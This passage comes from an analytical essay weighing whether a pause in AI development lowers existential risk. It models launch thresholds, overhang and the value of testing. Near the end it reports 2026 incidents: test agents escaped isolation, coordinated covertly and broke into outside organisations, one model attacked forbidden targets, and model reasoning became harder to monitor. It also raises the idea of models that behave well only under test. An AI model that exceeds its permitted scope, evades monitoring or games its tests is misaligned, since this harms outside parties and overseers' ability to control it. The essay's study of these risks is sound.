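The 97% threshold has also drawn the moral objection that it can justify an outcome almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the risk at launch could stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Under the formula, a launch would then be acceptable even if it were certain to kill 97% of people, provided the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average is again 42 years per person.

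The critics then argue that Bostrom's gamble is worse than the exchange. In the exchange, 3% of people are certain to survive, and they can have descendants and rebuild. The gamble carries a 97% chance that everyone dies and no future generations exist. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the exchange, so if the exchange is horrible, the gamble must be too.

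Bostrom replies that his simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%. He did not intend it to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores how the extra years are distributed and whether each additional year is less valuable than the last. His later models account for some of this, but he does not claim that they settle any policy question.

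The exchange also leaves a small minority with everything and the rest dead, whereas a gamble that affects everyone together leaves either everyone dead or everyone long-lived. People who dislike unequal outcomes will object to the exchange even if a fair lottery picked the survivors.

The defence works against the charge that Bostrom endorses mass killing, but it leaves open how to compare a death that a launch causes with a death that a launch might have prevented. The formula gives them equal weight, but many people would blame a factory that gave somebody cancer much more than a scientist who retired a year before finding the cure. Supporters of faster AI reply that a government banning the research is like a man who stops a surgeon at gunpoint during an operation, which is closer to killing than to failing to help.

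Suppose that each year lost to a failed launch counts w times as much as a year lost because the cure came late. The threshold between launching now and never launching becomes:

p = B / (B + w × L)

With w equal to 10 and L to 40, the break-even risk is about 5% if success adds 20 years of life and 77% if it adds 1,360. The guess is that common-sense morality sets the limit at 5% to 20%. If people expect superintelligence to add 20 years to their lives, that limit only requires them to regard a death in a failed launch as between two and ten times as bad as one from a late cure. If they expect 1,360 extra years and count them all equally, they have to regard it as well over a hundred times as bad. People who would stop at such low risks seem more likely not to believe in the 1,360 years, or not to want them much.

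### Accepting a higher total risk for a safer five years

If people alive now value safe years for their own sake, they may want a delay even when it makes the catastrophe more likely in the end. A supporter of a pause who was pessimistic about AI gave an example during an online debate in 2023. This person thought that only a public campaign could bring about a pause in time, but that its side effects would make things worse later. In the example, without a campaign, the chance of death is 55% spread over the next five years and 82% in total over roughly ten years. With one, there is no danger for five years, but the total chance of death is 89%.

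An opponent calculated the effect on people with 40 years left to live. Postponing a 55% chance of death by five years gains them 2.75 years on average. Adding 7 percentage points to the risk later, when they have 30 years left, loses them 2.1 years on average. The opponent conceded that the pause gives them a net gain of 0.65 of a year, although it raises the total risk.

That result is fragile because it leaves out the benefits of a successful launch, which the campaign makes 7 percentage points less likely. If success would add more than about nine years to people's lives, the campaign does more harm than good. The opponent also objected that a campaign might be strong enough to do the damage but too weak to bring about the pause. On the same figures, if the damage occurs whether or not the pause does, the pause has to happen at least 76% of the time for the campaign to break even.

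The two also disagreed about what people want, though neither gave evidence. The supporter thought that many people care more about life as they know it than about a chance of extreme longevity in virtual worlds. The opponent doubted that people would agree to lower the risk in 2028 if that raised the risk in 2033 by more, and saw no reason to follow a person-affecting view where it conflicts with common intuitions.

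### Counting people who do not exist yet

On an impersonal view, the years at stake for people now alive are a tiny part of the total value at stake. The best-known argument for this is Bostrom's own, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity spreads through space, it could support an immense number of worthwhile lives, and each year of delay wastes some of them. But galaxies last for billions of years, and people can realistically delay this expansion only by years or decades, so the risk that it never happens matters far more than when it happens.

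If the future lasts a billion years, a ten-year delay loses one hundred-millionth of it. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point gains 1% of it, or ten million years' worth. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

On an impersonal view, a perfectly safe pure postponement is a negligible loss. The background hazard, such as the small chance of a nuclear war during the wait, matters much more. In the earlier example, a yearly hazard of 0.1% over a ten-year wait added 0.8 percentage points to the total risk. By Bostrom's arithmetic, that is as bad as a delay of eight million years.

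Few people seem comfortable taking these numbers literally. By the same arithmetic, reducing existential risk by 0.001 percentage points is worth 10,000 years, so a five-year delay that achieves this is well worth accepting. A critic who would refuse it can argue that predictions get worse the further ahead they reach, so even someone who cares equally about all generations should give distant benefits slightly less weight.

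A very small discount on future years is enough to overturn the extreme conclusions of *Astronomical Waste*. If each year counts 0.1% less than the one before, an endless future is worth about 1,000 years at full weight. Reducing the risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about ten years instead of ten million, and reducing it by 0.001 points justifies less than four days. A permanent extinction risk of 0.1% a year would have the same effect, so the extreme conclusions depend on humanity reaching a secure state, as the value of a reprieve did in Thorstad's calculations.

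Barnett argues that AI does not threaten the astronomical loss that Bostrom described. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave a lifeless or barely habitable planet, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably keep running, and they could build their own civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", in which machines take the place that humans might have occupied and intelligent life from Earth could still fill the universe.

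If he is right, the usual argument for delay is less purely utilitarian than it looks. It holds that preventing the loss of the whole future outweighs almost everything else, and that delaying AI gives researchers time to prevent it. But a utilitarian who cares about welfare wherever it occurs has no automatic reason to prefer a human future to a machine one. The argument also has to assume either that the machines' lives would contain less of value than human lives or that the survival of the human species matters in itself. People can believe the second, but it is a preference for one species and does not follow from an impartial concern for welfare.

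Defenders of delay have replied that the first belief is reasonable. Nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious, and a universe full of machines that felt nothing would be as empty as one where an asteroid had killed everyone. Even conscious machines might want things that humans would find worthless. These defenders say that anyone who claims a machine civilisation would be roughly as good as a human one has to provide evidence, not just call doubters prejudiced.

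Barnett's side replies that the machines' civilisation could turn out much better than ours by utilitarian standards rather than worse, and that no one has shown which is more likely. It is also unclear whose values should be used to judge, since one person's values, those of the present generation and those of the species over thousands of years all differ.

Uncertainty does not make the two futures equal in expected value, though. Human life contains some things that are known to be good, and the only direct evidence of what makes a life worth living comes from lives like ours. If there is a 50% chance that the machines would feel nothing, and otherwise their lives would be as good as human ones, then replacing humanity loses half of the expected value of the future, which is still an astronomical loss. Barnett's argument works only if the chance of a better machine civilisation makes up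 the difference almost exactly, and a lack of evidence either way is a weak reason to believe that it does.

Other defenders accept that they value humanity's survival for its own sake. One thought experiment is meant to show that most people value it less than they suppose. In one scenario, everyone alive enjoys a hundred years of utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens inherit the planet. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and then a new set of humans takes over. Most people would surely choose the first, but that shows only that they would not give up a century of happiness and suffer two years of torment to preserve the species. A fairer test would give the living the same prospects in both scenarios and change only who came after them.

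The dispute matters less for a pure postponement than for other delays. Barnett's argument removes a reason for valuing reductions in total risk, but a pure postponement leaves the chance of replacement unchanged, so it brings no such reduction. Whether machines or humans would inherit the future, the impersonal loss from a safe ten-year wait is a hundred-millionth of that future, and people alive now have much larger gains or losses at stake.

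## Does a delay shorten or lengthen the dangerous period?

So far we have assumed that a delay moves the dangerous period without changing its length. A real delay might also lengthen it. The world could get stuck at a stage where AI can help someone cause a catastrophe and nobody can stop it, and every extra year there adds state risk. Or a delay might shorten the period, if chips and research methods accumulate during a pause and developers then move quickly through the dangerous stages.

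Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most developed argument that slowing down adds danger. They think people who care about humanity's long-run survival should usually want technology to move faster.

### Danger at each level of technology

They first assume that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A, and that technology can advance faster or slower but only along a fixed path. A covers everything people know how to do at that point, including how to engineer a pathogen and how to detect and vaccinate against one. The hazard rate rises if the next decade's discoveries help attackers more than defenders, and falls if they help defenders more.

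On a graph of the hazard rate against time, the area under the curve is the cumulative hazard, the sum that determines total risk. One can also add up the same area level by level. The time the world spends around a given level is one divided by the speed of progress there, written Ȧ, so:

cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA

Doubling the speed of technological progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the hazard accumulated there. Suppose technology takes six years to advance from one level to another, with a hazard rate of 1% a year. This adds 0.06 to the cumulative hazard. At twice the speed, the same advance takes three years and adds 0.03.

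People living through such an acceleration might well think it reckless, since the dangerous levels would arrive sooner and the yearly risk would jump. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that this would be an "illusion of risky growth", because the total risk would still fall.

A temporary speedup lowers the total risk only if the area under the hazard curve is finite. If the area is infinite, it stays infinite after the speedup, and catastrophe remains certain. A permanent speedup can make survival possible. Suppose the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows in proportion to time, the yearly risks are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on, and their sum grows without limit. If technology grows with the square of time, the yearly risks are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, and so on, and their sum is finite, so there is a chance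 of survival.

Permanent stagnation would fix the hazard rate above zero forever, which makes catastrophe certain eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were replayed enough times, one replay would presumably end in catastrophe.

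### Richer societies buy more safety

Nothing in this first model gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner, a government that can give up some consumption to make the world safer, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Technology sets the most that people could consume, and the planner lets them consume a fraction x of it. The hazard rate is then:

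δ = constant × A^α × x^β

With α above zero, new technology always makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same. Under the further assumption that β is larger than α, a society that froze its consumption and spent all further growth on safety would see the hazard rate fall.

At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are poor enough to value extra consumption highly and the future they would be protecting is worth less. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. The hazard rate rises and then falls. "Existential Risk and Growth" calls this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve that economists draw for pollution.

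The risk of catastrophe falls fast enough for long-run survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly as consumption grows. The parameter γ measures how quickly it declines. Humanity has a chance of surviving if γ is above 1, but catastrophe is certain if γ is 1 or below, even under the planner's best policy. The model uses a γ of 1.5, in line with macroeconomic estimates.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. It uses a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year today that starts falling in about 25 years, which gives humanity roughly a 65% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If all technology jumped ahead ten years today, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year halt to all technology would add one percentage point of cumulative hazard and lower the chance by about 0.6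 percentage points.

These changes are small next to a 20% risk at launch because the danger in this simulation is spread over centuries. With the simulation's parameter values, the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Someone who expects AI to bring most of the danger within a decade is assuming a very different hazard curve.

The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future. But the planner does have to weigh the risk correctly at that discount rate, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work by Shulman and Thornley arguing that actual policy falls far short of this. If nobody buys the extra safety, growth can add danger. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), one version of the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, for a world run by transformative AI that does nothing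 to reduce existential risk. With steady growth, that hazard rate rises by the same amount each year. Catastrophe is then certain at any growth rate, but if the hazard starts near zero, doubling the growth rate shortens humanity's average survival by about 29%.

### Speeding up one technology alone

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their first result depends on two conditions. The world has to be on course to become safer eventually, which is the "time of perils" assumption that Thorstad disputes, and every technology that affects the hazard rate has to speed up together.

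They show what happens when the second condition fails. The hazard rate is still A × x, but x now represents safety tools and policies that improve on their own schedule, whatever happens to A. They set x = (1 + t)^−2, so safety measures cut the danger more as time passes, while technology grows as (1 + t)^k. The hazard rate is therefore (1 + t)^(k−2), and its sum over all time is finite only if k is below 1. Raising k from below 1 to above 1 reduces the chance of long-run survival from a positive value to zero.

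Suppose the hazard rate starts at 1% a year, and compare k = 0.5 with k = 1.5:

| Chance of surviving for | Slower technology (k = 0.5) | Faster technology (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 98.2% | 83.4% |
| 1,000 years | 98.1% | 54.2% |
| 10,000 years | 98.0% | 13.8% |
| Forever | 98.0% | 0% |

The hazard rate falls in both columns, but it falls fast enough only with the slower technology. After a century, it is about 0.1% a year with the faster technology and about 0.001% with the slower one.

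This example is closer to a pause on AI than the general result is, because almost nobody proposes to halt vaccines, disease surveillance and computer security along with AI. If those keep improving during an AI pause, the pause lowers the danger. With the slower technology in the table, a ten-year pause at the start, with x still improving, cuts the cumulative hazard from 2 points to 1.4. With the faster technology, even this pause doesn't save humanity, because the danger again falls too slowly once the pause ends.

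A pause would also hold back safety tools that depend on AI, such as systems that find software flaws or help design vaccines. How much a pause helps therefore depends on how far defence can progress without the paused technology.

People can also change the direction of technology, not only its speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one-dimensional, and studies its direction instead. In Gan's model, a laboratory divides its computing power among making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving computing power from customers to safety research, most of it early, cuts the chance to 51% without delaying any capability. These figures rest on assumed parameters, but they show that a slowdown must be judged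 against measures that delay nothing.

### Danger that comes from the experiments

The results so far concern state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat transition risk separately, by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of development as well as on the level reached:

δ = constant × A^α × Ȧ^ζ × x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly danger responds to speed. If progress doubles in speed, the danger per year is multiplied by 2^ζ, but the dangerous period lasts half as long, so the total danger over the same amount of progress is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). When ζ is 1, speed makes no difference to the total, as with the virology experiment, which carries the same risk this year or next. When ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total danger. When ζ is below 1, going faster reduces the total danger.

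A value above 1 means that experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than one after another. That seems plausible for AI. If a company builds two generations of models in the time it used to spend on one, its staff have less time to find the faults of the first before the second inherits them.

Under the planner's best policy, faster progress can lower transition risk even when ζ is well above 1. Once the planner has started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation (β = 2, γ = 1.5), that limit is 5. The result relies heavily on safety measures that protect against several experiments for the same cost as one. Testing wastewater for new pathogens is such a measure, since one system covers every laboratory in the region, but safety equipment that each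 laboratory has to buy for itself is not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the result relies on such measures, and say that the model is not a thorough study of transition risk.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also changed how they present their conclusion. In the abstract of the December 2024 version, they conclude that a sector-neutral acceleration lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs, except when policy fails in extreme ways or acceleration itself adds danger. In the abstract of the version dated 23 December 2025, they argue that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high", and that a society growing more slowly than this gains both consumption and safety by speeding up. They now argue against earlier models in which stagnation is perfectly safe.

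2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a column for business executives, quotes a passage from the new version. According to the passage, if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth increases transition risk, and the safest growth rate may be finite. But that rate stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all". The column concludes that slowing down usually raises the chance that civilisation fails. That doesn't follow, because a positive safest speed could still be a tenth of the present speed of AI development. To tell whether development is now faster or slower than the safest speed, one needs to know how large the state risk is and how steeply danger rises with speed.

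### A pause before the danger and a pause during it

Suppose the dangerous period lasts six years, carries a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, and ends in a secure state. Before it begins, the background risk is 0.1% a year. A three-year pause in which nobody learns anything can come before the dangerous period or during it.

| | Years at 0.1% | Years at 1% | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
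|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 6 | 6.0 points | 5.8% |
| Three-year pause before the danger | 3 | 6 | 6.3 points | 6.1% |
| Three-year pause during the danger | 0 | 9 | 9.0 points | 8.6% |

Both pauses add risk, but the second adds ten times as many points as the first. The difference matters most when people count on using the pause to make AI safer. A pause before the dangerous period offsets its added risk if it cuts the later danger by 5%, from 6 points to 5.7. A pause that begins just as the dangerous period starts has to cut the later danger by half. One that begins a year in has to cut the remaining danger by 60%, and one that begins three years in has to remove all of it. A three-year pause that begins later than that can't offset its added risk by making the remaining years safer, unless the pause itself also becomes safer as it goes on.

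The contrast between early and late pauses is sharper if the danger grows as AI improves. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate at full speed climbs about 250-fold, from 0.0047 a month to 1.20, and half of it at any moment is state risk. A twelve-month pause at the start adds only 0.018 of cumulative hazard from waiting, while a one-month pause just before the end would add about 0.57, over thirty times as much. The scenario assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, but anyone who believes that danger rises steeply with capability has the same reason to pause early.

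A late slowdown can also bring a second country into the dangerous period. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival country that starts six months behind the leader. In this scenario, some rules that make the leader's own laboratories safer, such as a cap on monthly risk, raise the chance of catastrophe worldwide because they slow the leader late, when its rival can catch up at a high level of capability. Reserving minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research spreads the delay more evenly and avoids this effect.

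These comparisons assume that existing AI systems stay in use during the pause. If governments took them out of use, the hazard rate would drop and a pause during the dangerous period would add much less risk. Governments could do this for models that run only in a company's data centres, but it would be close to impossible for models whose weights (the numbers that determine their behaviour) anyone can download and copy.

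### What builds up while developers wait

A pause can also change how long the dangerous period lasts afterwards. During a pause, manufacturers may keep making chips, and researchers may keep finding better methods through small experiments. This would create an overhang, a stock of unused computing power and methods that allows a sudden advance when the pause ends.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, gave the best-known version of this worry in her EA Forum essay *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She thought a pause would raise the chance of a "fast takeoff", in which one or a few AI systems suddenly become far more capable. When AI improves gradually, developers can find and fix one model's problems before they build a much stronger one. After a pause, they could skip several intermediate models at once.

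Gan's assumptions allow an estimate of how large the jump would be. Computing power doubles every six months, and four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. The climb from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts takes 18 months at full speed. If developers stop at the bottom and then resume at full speed, the climb afterwards takes:

| Length of pause | Computing power keeps doubling every 6 months | It doubles once a year during the pause | It stops growing during the pause |
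|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 11.2 months | 14.4 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 6.5 months | 11.2 months | 18 months |
| 5 years | 1.0 month | 4.8 months | 18 months |

After a one-year pause, developers reach the top of the climb only about five months late, because they make up the rest of the time. After a five-year pause, computing power has grown about a thousandfold, and a climb that would have taken a year and a half takes a month. These figures don't include any improvement in methods during the pause, which would shorten the climb further.

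The answer therefore depends on whether chips would keep accumulating during a pause. Gan assumes that they would, whatever the rules, and cites a finding that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. But no government has yet imposed an industry-wide pause, so that finding doesn't show what would happen during one. AI companies' accounts offer limited evidence both ways. Gan quotes a 2026 filing in which Anthropic says that it can move its computing power between research and customers, and that demand has historically exceeded its capacity. A company in that position could use its idle research chips to serve customers and buy more chips with the income. On the other hand, Gan reports that, in one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power was for uses other than serving paying customers. A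 ban on training would remove much of the reason for that spending, and chip makers would presumably expect fewer orders. Chips already ordered would still arrive, so growth would probably slow after a year or two rather than stop at once.

Defenders of a pause also reply that developers don't have to use the overhang all at once. A laboratory that starts a year late has four times the computing power at each stage, so it can follow its original schedule with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and use the rest for safety. Regulators could also lift the limit in steps. This is a good reply if there is only one developer, or if a treaty outlasts the pause, but it is weaker if several developers are racing, because each has a reason to use all its computing power.

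The overhang may also end the pause. In Gan's two-country scenario, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the beginning, but only 5.74 months after two years, because its computing power has grown. Each side then has less time to respond if the other cheats. In his example, the agreement stops being worth keeping for both countries after 18.9 months, unless monitoring is cheaper or they do matching safety research. If the pause collapses this way, the two rivals race with more hardware than they had before it.

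### A shorter period can be safer or more dangerous

A shorter dangerous period reduces state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results concern a world that permanently falls behind its old path, so they don't show that a pause is harmful if developers later catch up. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this kind of temporary setback a temporary level effect and classify its effect on total risk as ambiguous. The effect depends on whether the levels where the world waits are safer than the levels it would otherwise have reached in those years.

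Suppose the overhang in the example halves the dangerous period from six years to three. After a three-year pause, the period still ends on the same date as it would have without one, but state risk is 0.1% a year instead of 1% for three of the six years. State risk over the six years falls from 6 points to 3.3, of which 0.3 comes from the pause.

Now add transition risk. Suppose that the experiments in those six years contribute another 4 points at the normal speed, which makes 10 in all. After the pause they take place twice as fast, and the total depends on ζ:

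| | State risk | Transition risk | Risk during the pause | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 points | 9.5% |
| Pause, ζ = 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.3 | 7.3 points | 7.0% |
| Pause, ζ = 1.5 | 3 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 points | 8.6% |
| Pause, ζ = 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.3 | 11.3 points | 10.7% |

In the last row, the danger per year grows with the square of the speed. Each year is four times as dangerous and there are half as many years, so transition risk doubles and the pause makes things worse. The pause breaks even when ζ is about 1.74. Belrose's worry about fast takeoff amounts to a claim that ζ is high, but no one has measured ζ. Someone who thinks ζ is 1 should welcome an overhang, an odd conclusion that few people on either side of the debate seem to have drawn.

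The same arithmetic gives a safest speed, as in the December 2025 version. If m is the speed relative to normal and ζ is 2, the total risk is 6/m + 4m points, which is lowest when m is about 1.2, slightly faster than normal. If the state risk were 1 point instead of 6, the safest speed would be half of normal. With ζ at 2, developers should slow down whenever transition risk at the current speed is larger than state risk.

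### How dangerous is it to stand still now?

If the state risk is tiny, waiting adds little danger. At 0.1% a year, sixty years of waiting would add as much danger as the six-year period in the example. At 1% or 2% a year, even a pause of a few years would add substantial danger.

Published figures cover about that range. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 0.1% matches the Stern Review's. Gan's scenario implies a state risk of about 2.8% a year once AI automates software engineering, before any safety research. That figure follows from the 75% chance of catastrophe he took from the AI Futures Project. Starting from Samotsvety's 25% would give about 0.6% a year, and starting from 5%, the low end of the median answers he cites from surveys of AI researchers, would give 0.1%. In each case the assumed total largely determines the state risk, so these figures aren't independent evidence of it.

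In 2026 there were finally real incidents to study. In July, agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reported that Anthropic's models had got into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

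The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested for similar behaviour in simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute gave agents tasks with a limited set of targets. An early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, attacked targets outside that set in 29.2% of runs without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

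These results show that developers can't yet keep their agents inside the limits they set, which makes it hard to believe that a world frozen at today's level of AI would carry no state risk from AI. But they are little help in estimating the risk of extinction, which would be the number of break-ins a year multiplied by the chance that any one of them grows into something that kills everyone. Nobody has data on that chance. Four organisations suffered break-ins in these cases and no catastrophe followed. Even if the four were independent trials, a standard 95% confidence limit on the chance that such a break-in leads to catastrophe would be 53%, so four cases are too few to show that the chance is low. Common sense suggests it is far below 53%, since an agent that breaks into a website is a very long way from being able to kill eight billion people.

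In the institute's comparison, one model attacked forbidden targets nearly five times as often as an earlier one from the same company. If the pattern continues, the hazard rate is now rising with capability, and a pause today would add less state risk than one a few generations later. But two models in one simulation, with the safeguards off, are weak evidence for a trend, and a tendency to attack is only part of what makes a system dangerous.

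It is also unclear which kind of risk these incidents are. The break-ins happened while companies were testing their models, and in that respect they look like transition risk. A pause that covered testing as well as training would have prevented them. But once anyone can download a model with the same abilities, a halt to new training would not reduce the danger, because people could still run that model at any time.

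## Does extra time make advanced AI safer?

People who want a pause usually expect safety researchers to use the time to lower the risk at launch. Whether the risk falls depends partly on what AI developers do in the meantime, because their work may make safety harder to achieve.

### Calendar time, fixed capability and faster safety work

Suppose a company delays the launch of a superintelligent system from 2030 to 2031. If it spends the year training an even more capable system and launches that instead, safety researchers get an extra year but have a harder system to make safe. If it stops training, they get an extra year to work on the system it already has. The company could also keep the 2030 date and get more safety work done before then by hiring more researchers, giving them more computing power, or handing part of the research to AI systems.

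The numbers in this example are invented. Launching today's strongest system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Developers build one new generation a year, and each is 1.5 times as risky to launch as the one before. A normal year of safety work cuts the risk of launching any given system by 20%.

| What happens during the year | Effect of capability | Effect of safety work | Risk at launch after a year |
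|---|---|---|---|
| Capability grows, normal safety work | × 1.5 | × 0.8 | 12% |
| Capability grows, twice the safety work | × 1.5 | × 0.64 | 9.6% |
| Capability fixed, normal safety work | × 1 | × 0.8 | 8% |
| Capability fixed, twice the safety work | × 1 | × 0.64 | 6.4% |

In the top row, the researchers make good progress over the year, but the launch still becomes more dangerous. They would have to cut the risk by a third every year to offset the growth in capability. When capability stays fixed, any safety progress lowers the risk. If developers then resume and build the next generation, it arrives a year late with a risk of 9.6% instead of 12%.

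Doubling the safety work achieves the same 9.6% with no delay if it doesn't also speed up capability, but it might. Companies learned to train language models on people's ratings of their answers partly to make them safer, and the same method made them useful products. Some critics of a pause conclude that safety and capability research are almost inseparable. In the example, doubling the safety work has no benefit if the extra research also raises the yearly growth in danger from a factor of 1.5 to about 1.9.

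### What someone would have to measure

The benefit of a pause depends on how much the risk at launch falls each year for a system of a given capability. Bostrom writes this as a fraction g. If the risk starts at p₀ and capability stays fixed, then after t years it is:

p(t) = p₀ × (1 − g)^t

If g is 10%, a 20% risk falls by two percentage points in the first year and by about one point in the seventh. A 5% risk falls by only half a point in the first year. So two people who agree about how fast researchers make progress can still disagree about how much a year is worth if they start with different estimates of the risk.

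To measure g directly, researchers would have to build the same system twice, once with the safety methods of 2026 and once with those of 2027, then launch both many times and count the catastrophes. Nobody can do that, so researchers count smaller failures, such as how often a model deceives its user or obeys a malicious instruction. But comparing this year's model with last year's doesn't isolate the effect of safety work, because the newer model is usually more capable as well.

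Company reports from 2026 have this problem. OpenAI reported in September that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor. This is a loss for safety because developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, partly to catch it planning something it shouldn't. Anthropic's overall risk rating rose from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for its successor, Claude Opus 5.5. In both cases time had passed and safety researchers had been at work, yet the newer model was worse on these measures. This is evidence against relying on calendar time alone, but it is weak evidence about g, because the safety work may have lowered the risk while greater capability raised it by more. To separate the two effects, a company would have to apply its newest safety methods to its older model and test it again. A company's verbal rating of its own product is also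 very coarse, so one step could reflect a large or small change in danger.

### What researchers could do with a year

Some of the benefit of an extra year would come from new researchers learning the field and current ones finishing projects that a race would cut short. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking only for himself, supports restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, published on 19 March 2026. But he thinks human researchers in alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, are too scarce and slow to rely on. If the problem is hard and only humans work on it, they will need a very long time.

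Researchers could also use the extra time to work on a model that already exists. Anthropic has described a procedure in which its staff would audit a model at several points during training, using many methods in parallel. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, rewind the fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour) as far as necessary and try again. They would repeat this until the model appeared well aligned or kept failing in the same ways. In the second case, they would change plans and explain as best they could why the problem seemed intractable. Each round takes time, and a company in a race has a reason to do fewer. Repeated failure would also be useful as evidence that nobody should launch the system yet.

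Developers can also use the extra time to test systems better. Bostrom distinguishes work that makes a system less dangerous from work that reveals how dangerous it is. In his model, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its own risk of causing a catastrophe. Suppose a company has built a system and thinks the risk of launching it is equally likely to be 50% or 2%. If the company launches immediately, the average risk is 26%. If it runs three tests and launches only after three passes, a system with a 50% risk gets through one time in eight, and a system with a 2% risk gets through 94% of the time. The average risk of a system that has passed is then 7.6%, even though nobody has made it safer.

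Testing helps only if the company is willing to hold back a system that fails. Tests also separate terrible systems from decent ones much better than they separate decent ones from good ones. If a system is equally likely to carry a 20% risk or a 10% risk, five passes in a row raise the probability that the risk is 10% only from 50% to 64%. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well until launch, in which case more tests of the same kind would add no information.

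Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, would use the time to make people more intelligent so that they could solve the alignment problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on biological brains. Scientists would have to get the enhancement to work and produce the enhanced people, who would do their research at the speed of human thought. Copying the working structure of a human brain into a computer would remove the limit on speed, but he thinks the technology is far away, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

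Carlsmith also doubts that a pause could last that long. Research keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given level of performance. By one estimate he cites, that requirement has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a rule-breaker with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since researchers would have less computing power for experiments. But if a pause can last only a few years, the work done during it has to pay off in that time, and Carlsmith favors alignment research on actual AI systems, much of it done by AI.

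### Does safety research need stronger models?

Safety research may yield less and less while AI capability is held fixed. Bostrom argues that before superintelligent AI is possible, researchers can study only its forerunners, and their tests are limited because they don't yet know which algorithms and designs it will use. Once a system exists that developers could launch, researchers can run it in confinement, probe how it behaves and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress at that point, a "safety windfall", followed by slower gains as the easier problems run out. On this view, a few months' delay once such a system exists would improve safety more than a year's delay before then.

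Critics of a pause made a more sweeping version of this argument in 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's strongest model. They said that nobody gets a complicated machine right the first time, so engineers have to repeatedly find and correct its failures. A pause would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which the critics thought was already about as well aligned as it could be. People could still trick it into breaking its rules, but the critics argued that even the best humans can be manipulated.

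The critics also cited the field's history. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, and they produced theory, philosophical arguments and experiments on toy problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has since admitted that its efforts failed. The critics feared that a pause would bring back those conditions, and that plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

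The history supports a narrower conclusion than the one drawn from it. Before 2020 researchers had no general systems to study, but during a pause today they could study every model that companies have already built. The break-ins of 2026 showed that current models still have serious faults to investigate.

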